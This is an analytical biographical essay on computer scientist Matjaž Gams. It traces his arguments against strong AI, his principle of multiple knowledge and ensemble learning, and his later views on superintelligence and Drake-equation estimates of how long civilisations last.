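# Matjaž Gams on machine intelligence, superintelligence and society, from 1991 to 2026

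## Gams's career and the 1990s dispute over whether computers can think

Matjaž Gams is a Slovenian computer scientist at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. He has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 1970s and edits the computing journal *Informatica*. In the 1990s he argued that computers of the kind then in use would never think, however fast they became. By 2025 he was saying in lectures that superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms humans in almost every domain, could arrive within a few years.

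Gams's undergraduate thesis of 1978, the earliest work listed on his Chessprogramming Wiki page, was about computer-generated chess endgames. His master's thesis of 1981 was about reasoning about electric circuits. His doctorate, in 1989, dealt with machine learning and the use of several models at once. A model here is one representation of a problem, such as a set of learned rules, that produces answers about it. He later developed this work into the principle of multiple knowledge, the claim that several models combined generally do better than one.

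Gams ran the Jožef Stefan Institute's Department of Intelligent Systems for years and is most likely now an ordinary member of it, though sources disagree about his present post. The institute's *Annual Report 2017* names him as head of the department, in a caption about his election that December to Slovenia's National Council. The institute's current departmental page, *Intelligent Systems E9*, lists Mitja Luštrek, his former doctoral student, as head. The national research register, in COBISS's *PhD Matjaž Gams*, lists Gams as a full-time researcher in the department, and his own home page doesn't say he is head. An online biography says he also leads an agent-systems group, but it seems less reliable because it still calls him head of the department.

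The Slovenian Society Informatika has published *Informatica* since 1977, according to Informatica's *About the Journal*. The journal's masthead lists Gams as editor in chief, which matters for weighing his papers because many of them appeared there. His main statement of the 1990s appeared in a special issue, Informatica's *Mind <> Computer* (1995), which he guest-edited with two others. One of them, Xindong Wu, handled Gams's paper, and Gams handled Wu's. Two anonymous referees read each paper, so Gams was not simply publishing his own work, but the process was not fully independent.

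### From believer to sceptic

At the start of 1990, Gams still thought computers might become self-aware. In *Trends of Computer Progress*, Gams and Žitnik (1990) reported that the number of components on a square millimetre of chip rose a hundredfold every ten years, and estimated that computers became about a million times more capable in the same time. They saw no reasonable limit to this progress. They expected systems to learn from experience once engineers had overcome two barriers, parallel processing and artificial intelligence, and thought that at around that point computers "might become aware of themselves".

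Five years later he still accepted the growth curve but no longer expected the awakening. In *Strong vs. Weak AI*, Gams (1995) admitted that "a couple of years ago" he had not been much different from the field's naive enthusiasts. He attributed this to the way computer scientists are taught. Students learn about the Turing machine and the Church-Turing thesis, he argued, then forget the technical details and keep a vague conviction that a computer can do anything.

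A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of symbols and a fixed list of rules. At each step it reads one symbol, and the rules determine what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and which rule comes next. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can compute. It has no proof because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal notion.

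Gams saw the thesis as the foundation of the view he opposed. If thinking is a computation, a digital computer with enough speed, enough memory and the right program will think. This argument depends mostly on the premise that thinking is a computation. The thesis is about procedures, so one can accept it fully and still doubt that a brain follows one.

Gams also explains the best-known example of something no Turing machine can do. If a procedure T could determine whether any given procedure eventually stops, a programmer could use it to write a procedure U that runs forever if T reports that U's input stops, and stops otherwise. Suppose U is then given itself as input. If T reports that U stops, U runs forever; if T reports that U runs forever, U stops. T is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

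The Oxford physicist Roger Penrose based an argument against thinking computers on a close relative of this result, Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains a statement it cannot prove. Penrose argued that humans can still see that the statement is true, so human thought is not the running of an algorithm. Gams liked the conclusion but did not accept the argument as a proof. One objection he reports is that the statement is true only if the system is consistent, which nobody can prove for the complex systems mathematicians use. Another is that people may see the truth by fallible methods. He called Penrose's version an interesting but unproven hypothesis, which is fair, and he therefore needed a different argument for his own position.

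Turing's other contribution to the dispute was his test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell them apart. In 1950 he predicted that in about fifty years, with computer storage at around 10⁹, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. A questioner who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. The forecast is therefore weaker than people often suppose, because the machine only has to fool the questioner three times in ten.

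Gams thought it the most interesting scientific test available, but passing it would not have satisfied him. He borrowed a point from Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer: engineers can trace every step a program takes, while humans cannot report how they reach their own decisions. Gams argued that even a neural network that performed as well as a brain would therefore differ from one, because someone could read out its connection weights. This difference is slight, since a person can have a list of weights without understanding what the network does, and how easily outsiders can inspect something is little evidence of whether it thinks.

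### Three answers to two questions

On his web page *Weak Intelligence*, Gams sorts the disputants by whether they think computers can become intelligent. He uses "strong AI" for the thesis that running the right algorithm is enough for intelligence, whatever machine runs it. Its supporters think computers can become intelligent and that we only have to wait for faster ones. He counts the roboticist Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, among them. Supporters of weak AI, who include Gams and, by his account, Penrose, think computers cannot become intelligent unless engineers build them significantly differently. Mentalists, none of whom the page names, think computers will never become intelligent. They hold that mental states lie beyond formal science or outside the physical world altogether.

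Gams then asks whether machines in general can think. Supporters of both strong and weak AI now answer yes, since humans are a kind of machine too, and only the mentalists still answer no. So Gams objected to the design of the computer, and was never pessimistic about artificial minds in general.

The grouping is rough in places. It puts Minsky with strong AI, although the same page attributes to him a view of the mind as a society of smaller minds, which is close to Gams's own. Penrose is grouped with Gams, but he looked for the brain's extra power in quantum effects in its tissue, while Gams thought it came from the way thinking processes interact.

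The philosopher John Searle, who coined the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI", gave them different meanings. The University of St Andrews' *Strong AI and Weak AI* summarises his strong AI as the view that a computer with the right software is a mind, and his weak AI as the view that computers are powerful tools for studying minds and for other purposes. Searle was willing to grant that a machine could behave in every way like a person, but he denied that it would understand anything. A machine's behaviour therefore could not refute Searle, but it could refute Gams, who made a claim about what computers would fail to do.

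Today "weak AI" often has yet another meaning, narrow AI, which is a system that does one task, such as playing chess. Gams said that a chess program that beats most human players is not intelligent, and he used "weak AI" to mean a research programme for building intelligent machines.

Gams co-edited a book based on the special issue, *Mind Versus Computer, Were Dreyfus and Winograd Right?*, published by IOS Press. In its preface, Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who had turned against mainstream AI, complained that people kept using "strong AI" and "weak AI" in different senses. He also called the question "Can machines be intelligent?" incoherent. In his view, the useful question is whether a machine can do a particular thing, such as beat the world chess champion or find a cure for cancer.

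### The Fifth Generation, CYC and Sloman's scale

In their introduction to the special issue, the editors wrote that they believed Winograd, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and Dreyfus's brother Stuart had been right about AI all along. In his own paper, Gams used the fate of two very large projects as evidence.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was an effort to build new computers around logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine derives the answers. Other developed countries were frightened into starting their own projects. CYC, which the American researcher Doug Lenat began in 1984 with funding from a group of US companies, was meant to give a machine common sense by having people type it in. By 1995 the team had entered about a million assertions, but Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha thought CYC needed at least ten million items. Lenat had also predicted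 that machines would start learning by themselves once CYC became operational, around 1994, but Gams observed that nothing like that was going to happen.

Gams credited the Fifth Generation project with producing tens of working computer systems, and he thought CYC had shown that any intelligent program needs common-sense knowledge. But he concluded that neither project's basic direction could have led to intelligence, because both relied on formal computation and ignored biology and cognitive science.

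Two disappointing projects are weak support for such a strong conclusion. Gams himself attributes their commercial failure to competition from ordinary PCs and workstations, which were more general and improved faster than the big projects' special products. That explanation has very little to do with minds. In *A Debate on Strong AI*, the Polish logician Witold Marciszewski (1998) pointed out that the Japanese had used logic as logicians happen to have written it down, and that their failure does not show that some other logic, the one the brain itself uses, would fail too. Both projects also worked with hand-written symbols. The Dreyfus brothers' own article in the special issue describes a rival tradition that tried to model the brain with networks that learn, and the troubles of CYC are hardly evidence against that approach.

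Rejecting the claim that an algorithm is enough still leaves open what else a machine needs. Gams took his answer from Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, who had graded the possibilities. Sloman imagined an Undiscovered Algorithm of Intelligence and listed what might have to accompany it, from the strongest claim for AI to the weakest:

- **T1.** Nothing. Any copy of the algorithm has a mind, even a printed one. The stock objection is a book that records everything in Einstein's brain, since a book on its own does nothing.
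- **T2.** A reliable causal link between the program and whatever carries it out. In Searle's thought experiment of the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Sloman held that the link between man and book is too loose for understanding.
- **T3.** Many processes in constant communication, though a single processor may simulate them all.
- **T4.** Many processes on physically separate processors.
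- **T5.** Some component with powers beyond digital computing, perhaps chemical or biological.

The step from T3 to T4 is the odd one, because in theory one Turing machine can compute whatever many parallel machines can. Gams gave an engineer's reply, that a single processor simulating many processes has to keep checking on each of them, so it cannot respond freely to a changing environment, and that one fatal error brings everything down. Both points are true of real machines, but they concern timing and reliability. A much faster processor would also reduce the first problem, which fits poorly with Gams's view that speed was irrelevant.

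### The argument from faster computers

The abstract of the 1995 paper gives the lack of intelligence in the fastest and most complex computers as an example of what refutes strong AI. Gams credited this argument to Dreyfus, Searle and above all Maurice Wilkes, one of the builders of the first electronic computers. Wilkes had written in 1992 that all existing computer systems were totally unintelligent and that digital machines might be incapable of intelligence.

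Gams argues on the web page that computers double their performance every two years, while humans hardly improve from one generation to the next. If computers had been even slightly intelligent ten years ago, he reasons, their intelligence should be obvious by now. Since nobody sees any, he concludes that computers had no intelligence then and that more speed will not give them any.

Supporters of strong AI replied that the hardware still had far too little computing power. Moravec (1998) plotted the computing power that $1,000 would buy in a chart for his book *Robot*. It rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and faster still after that. People who read the curve as Moravec did expected human-like machines to come further along it, so the lack of them in the 1990s did not trouble them.

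Gams had made the same point himself in the 1990 paper on computer progress, where he and Žitnik imagined a first car that moves at 8 metres an hour and a second that moves at 8 kilometres an hour. The second car is a thousand times faster, but still nobody wants it. Another thousandfold increase would change that. If intelligence also appears only past some threshold, decades of unintelligent computers are to be expected, and the argument from faster computers fails.

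The 1990 paper had claimed that machines had become a million times faster, but doubling every two years gives a factor of only 32 in a decade. A millionfold gain with no sign of intelligence would be fairly strong evidence, but a 32-fold gain is not if the machines started far below a brain.

Strong AI always required the right program as well as speed. If nobody had yet written that program, faster chips alone would not have produced intelligence. The record up to the 1990s supports only the claim that adding speed to the programs of the day did not produce intelligence, which is narrower than the conclusion Gams drew. His argument also relies on observers to recognise machine intelligence when they meet it. Gams was confident that they would, although he had already ruled out brilliant chess as a sign of it.

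Ben Goertzel, a contributor to the 1997 book, argued for strong AI without mentioning speed. He reasoned that humans are intelligent and governed by the equations of physics, and that a Turing machine can approximate those equations as closely as one likes, so it can simulate intelligent behaviour. Marciszewski doubted the approximation step, because tiny differences grow into large ones in a chaotic system such as the weather, and nobody knows how fine a level of physics matters in the brain. His doubt is reasonable, but it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because a simulation that drifts away from one particular brain might still behave like another, equally intelligent one.

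Winograd, who was on Gams's side, recognized that a single working machine built on traditional lines would refute their claim, but that no number of failures could establish it, since the next attempt might succeed. In the 1995 paper, Gams set a condition for refutation that was harder to meet. Only an intelligent program built on a single model would count against weak AI, and it would not be enough for an intelligent program to run on an ordinary computer.

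## The principle of multiple knowledge and the book Weak Intelligence, 1991 to 2001

Gams could set that condition because he thought he had found what separates programs that might become intelligent from programs that never will. He had started from a much more practical claim. In *The Principle of Multiple Knowledge*, Gams and Križman (1991) argued that a computer usually does a hard real-life task better with several knowledge bases than with one, as long as the knowledge bases "reasonably cooperate". They observed that people routinely form expert groups and cross-check information, while programs nearly always relied on a single body of knowledge.

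By 1995 Gams had divided the claim into a general thesis and a strong thesis. The general thesis is that in real-life domains it is generally better to build and combine several models, each with a different viewpoint on the same problem, than to use one alone, provided someone can design a reasonable way of combining them. The strong thesis is that several models are "an integral and necessary part of intelligence in any machine or being". He didn't think they were sufficient for intelligence, or the only thing necessary. But he estimated that over 99 per cent of existing computer systems used a single model, so the strong thesis, if true, would rule out intelligence in nearly all of them.

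The proviso makes the general thesis hard to refute, since anyone whose combination fails can say it wasn't reasonable. The thesis needs some account of when combining works.

### Why one model falls short

In Gams's explanation, every model has its own structure and fits both the data and the noise in the data to it. A decision tree, for example, sorts cases through a series of tests, so it produces rules of that form even where the real pattern has a different one. During learning, it is hard to tell which structure will suit unseen cases, and different models usually suit different regions of the data. Someone who combines several models can often drop the parts that do badly.

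Gams and Križman used an example from Patrick Winston, an American AI researcher who had taught a program what an arch is from four arrangements of blocks, two of them arches and two near misses. His program's rule was that B supports A, C supports A, and B and C do not touch. Ross Quinlan's program FOIL starts from very general rules and narrows them only as far as the examples require. Given the same four arrangements, it stopped at an arch with one pillar: B supports A, and B does not touch C. GINESYS, a program of Gams's that keeps many rules, also found the mirror image, with C as the only pillar. A user who sees both rules can tell that the examples do not determine a single rule. GINESYS also produced Winston's full rule, but it was hard to find among tens of others with similar scores, and it took two more near misses to eliminate the one-pillar rules.

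Gams wrote that one can always turn a set of models, with more or less effort, into a single model that performs as well. In experiments he had reported in 1993, merging made the system simpler and more accurate. But he denied that a learning program could generally reach such a model without first building several.

This fits badly with the strong thesis. If someone merged an intelligent set of models into one model with the same performance, the result would seem to be an intelligent single-model system, which Gams said would prove weak AI wrong. He could reply that his condition was about designing such a system from scratch, and his wording allows that. But then the strong thesis would be about how to build an intelligent system, and no longer what the finished system has to contain.

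### Medical records and simulated models

The 1991 evidence came partly from two sets of medical records, with diagnoses mainly from autopsies. One set had 150 lymphography cases in 9 classes, and the other had 339 primary tumours in 22 classes. Over three years, Gams and Križman tested about 20 AI and statistical systems on these records several thousand times, each time dividing the records at random into learning and test data. They combined the best two methods in GINESYS, which came first in all but 3 of 164 comparisons, each based on the average of ten tests.

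However, the gain over the next best system was only about one percentage point. Results varied by around 5 points from test to test, and the gain was not significant in a t-test, a standard check on whether a difference could be due to chance. Gams and Križman replied that the gain appeared nearly every time they averaged ten tests, and that only 10 to 15 points separated the best system from a reasonably bad one. The second point is a fair defense of the gain's size, but all 164 averages came from reshuffling the same 489 records, so they are nowhere near 164 independent confirmations. The two methods also seem to have been chosen for GINESYS because they did well on those same records.

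In the simulations, each imaginary method was right half the time, independently of the others, and gave its answer a confidence figure. The program chose the answer with the highest figure. In one run the figures carried very little information, because the program made sure in only 10 per cent of cases that a right answer got a figure above 0.5 and a wrong one a figure below it. Accuracy was 50.1 per cent with one method, 52.3 with two, 54.5 with five and 55.7 with thirty.

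After more than 2,000 such tests with different settings, Gams and Križman listed three conditions for a significant gain. Confidence has to correlate with accuracy, no method can be much worse than the best one, and the methods can't be too similar. These conditions partly define what "reasonable" means, but the simulations don't show that real methods meet them.

A small invented example makes the conditions easier to see. Two independent models each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases correctly. Both are right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 4 per cent, and they disagree in the other 32. If a combiner picks the right model with probability q whenever they disagree, the accuracy of the pair is

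0.64 + 0.32q

Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gives 80 per cent, so the second model adds nothing. At q = 0.6 the pair reaches 83.2 per cent.

Gams wrote in 1995, citing his own average-case analysis, that in real-world domains combining has to be only slightly better than chance to help, with a success rate of around 0.6. This is consistent with the example, where any rate above 0.5 would help because the two models are equally accurate. If the second model is right only 70 per cent of the time, both are right in 56 per cent of cases and they disagree in 38 per cent. A combiner with q = 0.6 is then right 78.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than using the stronger model alone. To match the stronger model, it would have to choose correctly in about 63 per cent of the disagreements.

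Shared mistakes do more to reduce the gain from combining models. If two equally accurate models disagree in a fraction d of yes-or-no cases, and the combiner picks the right answer in a fraction q of those, the gain is d(q − 0.5). If the models always err together, d is zero and the pair stays at 80 per cent however good the combiner is. The simulated methods of Gams and Križman were independent and right half the time, so any two of them disagreed in half of all cases, and the rise from 50.1 to 52.3 per cent corresponds to a q of roughly 0.55. Real programs that learn from the same patients probably share many of their errors, which may explain the smaller real gain.

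### Later work on combining models

Later research, known as ensemble learning, has mostly supported the general thesis. In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman introduced bagging, which trains the same kind of model on many random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. His random forests of 2001 do this with decision trees and add randomness so that the trees differ more. With voting, no clever method is needed to combine the models. If three independent models are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6 per cent of the time, although real models are never fully independent.

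For numerical predictions, the squared error of the averaged prediction exactly equals the average squared error of the models minus the average squared distance of their predictions from that averaged prediction. Averaging therefore never does worse than the models do on average, and its advantage grows as their predictions differ more. It can still do worse than the best model, so the general thesis has to be qualified with "generally".

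Researchers have also trained a single network to imitate the answers of an ensemble, a method known as distillation. The imitating network often does better than an identical network trained on the original data, which is close to what Gams had claimed about merged models. But he also called it "practically impossible" to get the same performance by building only one model. That claim is too strong, because a larger or better-designed single model can sometimes beat a combination of weaker ones.

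He also cited theoretical work by Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth as showing that a combined system does at least as well as the best single one. Their guarantee for the weighted majority algorithm is weaker, since it only limits the algorithm's mistakes to a constant multiple of the best member's, plus a term that grows slowly with the number of members.

None of this tests the strong thesis. Gams never said that several models were enough to produce a mind, so a random forest is not a counterexample, even though it contains hundreds of models and nobody thinks it has a mind.

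### The case for the strong thesis

Gams relied mostly on analogies to support the claim that intelligence requires several models. One was that groups of experts do better than single experts. Split-brain patients, whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected, suggested to him that one head holds several processors. He also cited the biologist Gerald Edelman, who explained awareness by competition between groups of neurons, and a hypothesis that humans owe their success to growing multiplicity in their brains.

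Expert groups are decent evidence for the general thesis, since they are a case of it, but they provide little evidence about whether a single expert needs several models inside. The brain research is more relevant, but the strong thesis is about any machine or being, and humans are the only highly intelligent creatures we know. Birds fly by flapping their wings, but aeroplanes fly without doing so. Similarly, even if every human brain works with many models, they may be essential to intelligence or just the way evolution happened to produce it.

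Gams's most speculative support for the principle came from the many-worlds reading of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. The physicist David Deutsch had connected this picture with quantum computers, and Gams saw in it a "possible theoretical background" for the principle. But Deutsch also found that quantum machines, though potentially more parallel than ordinary ones, cannot compute anything a Turing machine can't, as Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) point out in *Are there new models of computation*. *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* makes the same concession, though it otherwise attacks that thesis. So even if one accepts many worlds, the physics doesn't supply the extra power Gams wanted.

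### *Weak Intelligence*

Gams brought these arguments together in *Weak Intelligence*, a 245-page book that Nova Science published in 2001. According to the contents list he put online, the book starts with the history of AI and the progress of computers, then covers the brain, the strong-weak dispute, Turing machines and Gödel's theorem. Next come the principle and its confirmations, a chapter on its consequences, another on many worlds and quantum computing, and one called "Strong AI Fights Back".

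One consequence of the principle is a conflict with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Gams had already argued in 1995 that the razor can mislead people who apply it blindly, because the best combination of models is more complex than the best single model. He thought a revised razor might still hold when comparing combinations.

The book's subtitle is *Through the Principle and Paradox of Multiple Knowledge*, and the paradox has its own section. Gams doesn't explain the paradox in the contents list or in his online summary of the book. It may involve merged models, but he doesn't connect the two in either place.

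In the summary, Gams argues from biology. Scientists who decoded the human genome were surprised that so few genes determine so much about us, so the genes' power must lie in their interactions. He says neurons only transmit 0 or 1, like switches, so their power must also come from how they interact. This is plausible, but the switches in a computer chip are also simple and do everything by interacting, so the argument gives no reason to think that brains can do something computers can't.

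Gams compares the principle with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In his 1995 version, Heisenberg's principle divides the world of atomic particles from the world of large objects, and multiple knowledge would similarly divide unintelligent systems from intelligent ones. But Gams's principle is less exact than Heisenberg's, which is a formula stating that the uncertainty in a particle's position multiplied by the uncertainty in its momentum cannot fall below Planck's constant divided by 4π. Heisenberg's principle also holds for large objects, though the effect is too small to notice. Gams has no corresponding quantity. He doesn't say how many models a mind needs or how to count them, so a program with a thousand rules could count as one model or a thousand.

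*Weak Intelligence* seems to have drawn no published review. The existing responses are to *Mind Versus Computer*, the earlier collection that Gams co-edited. Marciszewski reviewed Gams's chapter at some length but didn't discuss multiple knowledge. He objected that the "bold new ideas" Gams saw emerging after 1995, about Turing machines and Gödel's theorem, were sixty years old. Charles Dunlop reviewed the collection in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2000, and Gams replied in the same journal with *The Turing machine may not be the universal machine* (2002).

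### Does interaction beat the Turing machine?

When Gams presented the principle at conferences, he met two objections. One was that it contradicts the Church-Turing thesis. The reasoning was that a Turing machine with one tape can do everything a machine with many tapes can, so having many models shouldn't matter either. Gams replied that the essential difference is that several programs interact, and he cited the American computer scientist Peter Wegner, who had claimed that interaction is more powerful than algorithms.

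Wegner (1997) argued that a Turing machine can't receive input from the outside world while it computes, because its tape has to hold all the input at the start. Driving home from work requires new input on the way. He called a Turing machine with added input and output an "interaction machine" and held that no Turing machine can reproduce everything it does, because a finite tape can't represent a stream of input that someone outside can always extend. His simplest example is a program that only repeats its input. A person who knows no chess can win half the games against two masters in the same way, by copying each master's moves onto the other's board.

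The chess player's skill comes from the masters, and here the appeal to Wegner goes wrong. By interaction Wegner meant exchange with an outside environment that the system cannot control. He wrote that parallel and distributed computation "can, in the absence of interaction, be expressed by algorithms", and that several interactive parts may together form a non-interactive algorithm. By his account, then, a hundred models that exchange messages inside a closed computer have no more power than a Turing machine. His echo program does have more power, although it has no model of anything. Having many models is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the extra power Wegner described.

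In *Real AI*, Gams (1993) had also proposed that a program exhibits AI if it can change as a result of interactions with its environment, and in the summary he called agents on the Internet stronger in principle than stand-alone computers. This is much closer to Wegner's view. But it would put the dividing line between connected and isolated machines, so an ordinary computer with a network cable would be on the same side as a human.

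Wegner's claim has problems of its own. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, observed that he defines computability very differently from Church and Turing, and they concluded that the thesis survives. Cockshott and Michaelson replied more concretely that if every keystroke a computer receives during its working life is recorded and fed to a second computer with the same starting program, the second will go through the same states and print the same output, so the difference between live input and a tape is trivial.

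Live input differs in that nobody could have made the tape in advance. But the replay shows that each step the first computer took was an ordinary Turing-machine step and that anything new came in through the keyboard. Cockshott and Michaelson grant that this has some practical importance, because an isolated machine can never put out more information than its program contained, while a connected one can. To overturn the Church-Turing thesis, they require a machine that someone could physically build and that makes progress on a problem that Turing machines are known to be unable to solve, which an echo program does not do.

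The dispute continued in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), which presents an incompleteness theorem as a mathematical proof of Wegner's thesis. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin gave another proof, using many interacting components that each do only simple computation. This proof resembles Gams's picture more than the 1997 version did, but they still attribute the added power to interaction.

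In 1995 Gams suggested a compromise with the Church-Turing thesis, that a Turing machine might be able to run an intelligent program as long as nobody tried to design the program as a single model. If the program were "multiple enough" and had the other necessary properties, it could simulate intelligence. He left open the alternative, that intelligence requires a stronger kind of machine. *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope* takes a similar middle position, accepting the Church-Turing thesis but arguing that the way standard Turing machines operate is too limited for exploring what sophisticated machines can do. Gams's compromise makes the principle of multiple knowledge a claim about software design, which is easier to defend and which an engineer could act on.

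By the time of the book, Gams had adopted the bolder alternative. He writes in the summary that textbooks will need a new chapter explaining that the Turing machine is not the universal computing mechanism people took it for, and that humans, though slower, are in principle stronger computing mechanisms than current computers. He does not dispute the Church-Turing thesis for formal domains.

These claims were part of Gams's answer to the other objection, that everybody knows several heads know more than one, so the principle changes nothing. Besides the new chapter and the stronger humans, he listed two other consequences: that each of us has multiple personalities as an essential computing mechanism, and that we may be travelling through a huge number of possible universes, using information from others as well. The most important items depend on the claim that interacting programs outdo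 a Turing machine, and the last depends on speculative physics. Without them the general thesis remains, and it is more useful than the proverb because the 1991 simulations give conditions under which several heads do know more than one.

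## From exaggerated fears to real dangers, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 Gams still relied on the principle of multiple knowledge, but he now used it to argue that AI research makes people smarter. *The Unexpected Hanging Paradox from an AI Viewpoint* (Gams, 2014) starts from the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of up to three points a decade. Gams argued that computers, besides helping people solve problems, improve people's own abilities; for example, chess players who train with programs then play better against other humans. He hypothesized that knowledge of AI has a similar effect. To support this hypothesis, he wanted a problem that people had been unable to solve without that knowledge.

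He chose a well-known puzzle in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang at noon on a weekday next week, and that the day will surprise him. The prisoner reasons that it can't be Friday, because he would know by Thursday afternoon. Thursday is then the last possible day, so the same reasoning rules it out, and so on back to Monday. He concludes that he is safe. The executioner comes on Wednesday, and the prisoner is completely surprised.

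Gams treated the judge's sentence as a contract, which the judge breaks only if the prisoner can deduce the day of the hanging. A deduction has to be certain, so the prisoner gets only one in the week, like a coupon. Suppose only Thursday and Friday are left. If he still has the coupon on Friday, it saves him, so he concludes that the hanging must be on Thursday and uses the coupon that day. But the judge can then hang him on Friday, when he has no coupon left, so his prediction of Thursday was never certain.

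This works for the puzzle with a coupon. In the usual version, the prisoner isn't limited to one prediction and can reconsider what he knows every morning. Gams set this harder version aside without solving it, saying that allowing a new prediction each day "makes no sense".

The puzzle is weak evidence for the hypothesis in any case. Gams borrowed the form of his argument from computer science, where a single task can show that one mechanism is stronger than another, provided someone proves that the weaker one cannot do it. People's failure to agree on a solution before 2014 doesn't prove that they couldn't have found one. Gams conceded that similar solutions had already appeared and that nobody needs AI to understand his. He replied that AI was the only major change in his own knowledge since the years when he couldn't solve the puzzle, but this relies on his own recollection of a single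 case.

### Exaggerated fears

Gams did not yet think that machines were catching up. In *IJCAI 2015*, an editorial about that summer's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Argentina, Gams (2015) wrote of the "exaggerated danger" of AI ending the human race. He wrote that computers had "zero true understanding" and failed miserably when a questioner made up a new statement and asked what it meant. This was a fair description of the chatbots of 2015, and it also committed him to a test that a later program could visibly pass.

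He complained that other professions were leading the public discussion of AI, and he wanted formal procedures for getting AI researchers' opinions to the media. A conference panel on who speaks for AI had reached no authoritative answer. One speaker advised researchers to relax, saying that mortal fears follow every major new technology. Gams calls this speaker "Russel Norvig", apparently merging the names of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook together.

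By Gams's own account, however, the conference had no technical paper, workshop or tutorial on whether AI could destroy humanity. The experts he wanted journalists to listen to had not studied the question there, so their calm was weak evidence against the danger.

### The superintelligence issue

Two years later, on 29 December, *Informatica* published a special issue on that question, *Vol. 41 No. 4 (2017)*. Colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, had helped the journal find a guest editor, Roman Yampolskiy, who had written a technical book on superintelligence. Three more guest editors joined him: Nell Watson, an engineer and futurist; Matthijs Maas, a doctoral student working on law and global catastrophic risk; and Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher.

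*Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (Carey, Maas and colleagues, 2017) divided the issue's seven papers on superintelligence into four about what might happen and three proposing research. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor wrote about suffering risks, or s-risks, in which suffering occurs on an astronomical scale. They proposed that these might be about as severe and as probable as extinction risks. They treated superintelligence as both a possible cause of such suffering and a possible way to prevent or relieve it.

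Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Yampolskiy used a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to produce a catastrophe, to find where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel disagreed. Goertzel had defended strong AI in the 1997 book that Gams co-edited. Other papers dealt with extending human life, the mammalian roots of human values, and the kind of language faculty an AI would need to keep improving itself. The guest editors thought it was unclear whether superintelligence would come soon, or whether it would be beneficial or harmful by default.

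Gams gave his own position in *Editor-in-Chief's Introduction to the Special Issue on "Superintelligence"* (Gams, 2017), where he now called the dangers "real, not fictitious". The danger he had in mind was that people can misuse any major power, so his view had changed less than the phrase suggests. He still wrote that AI "stubbornly lacks general intelligence", cited *Weak Intelligence* for the claim that current computers do the wrong kind of computing, and thought the most advanced systems could not pass the Turing test. He suggested that there was perhaps no need to worry so much about a superintelligence that surpasses humans in every category.

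Gams was not entirely settled on this. In a keynote abstract from the same year (*Keynote lectures*), he promised to analyse the prospects of superintelligence using Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He expected the law to hold for decades.

Gams also wrote in the editorial that he and several other AI researchers considered rapid AI progress necessary "to prevent the decline or even the self-destruction of human civilization". He cited the Fermi paradox as evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

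### The argument from the silent sky

The paradox goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where all the aliens were. The editorial gives it only a few words, but together with Gams's other papers it yields this argument:

1. The galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars, so it should contain many civilisations even if only a small fraction of stars produce one.
2. Decades of searching have found none.
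3. Civilisations therefore tend to destroy themselves before others can detect them.
4. Humans are probably no exception.
5. Rapid progress in AI would help humans escape this fate.

Gams later helped to put numbers on it. Šircelj, Guzelj Blatnik and colleagues (2019), in *Expected human longevity*, with Gams as a co-author, used the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in the galaxy:

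N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars formed each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. fl is the fraction of habitable planets that develop life, fi the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence, and fc the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable. L is the average number of years such civilisations last. Šircelj and colleagues chose a value for N, drew the other terms at random from plausible ranges and solved for L. With N = 1, the median lifetime was 2,200 years. They concluded that humanity's maximum lifetime was about 10,000 to 20,000 years, perhaps up to 100,000, and that its likely lifetime was substantially shorter.

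Their median is proportional to N, which nobody knows. At N = 10,000, the highest value they considered compatible with the silence, the median is 22 million years. The short lifetimes they estimated also depend on life being fairly common. If life is a million times rarer than they assumed, civilisations have to last a million times longer to produce the same N. Yet in *Stop autonomous weapons*, an undated letter to the campaigner Mary Wareham, Gams called the results "conclusive" and said civilisation would most likely last 1,000 to 10,000 years. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) gives a similar limit of about 5,000 years, but only on optimistic assumptions about how often intelligence arises.

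The main published objection comes from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), the paper from which Šircelj and colleagues took their ranges. In it, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the paradox appears because people multiply best guesses as if they were certain. In their toy example, nine unknown factors each lie somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is practically zero. If the factors vary over their whole range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time.

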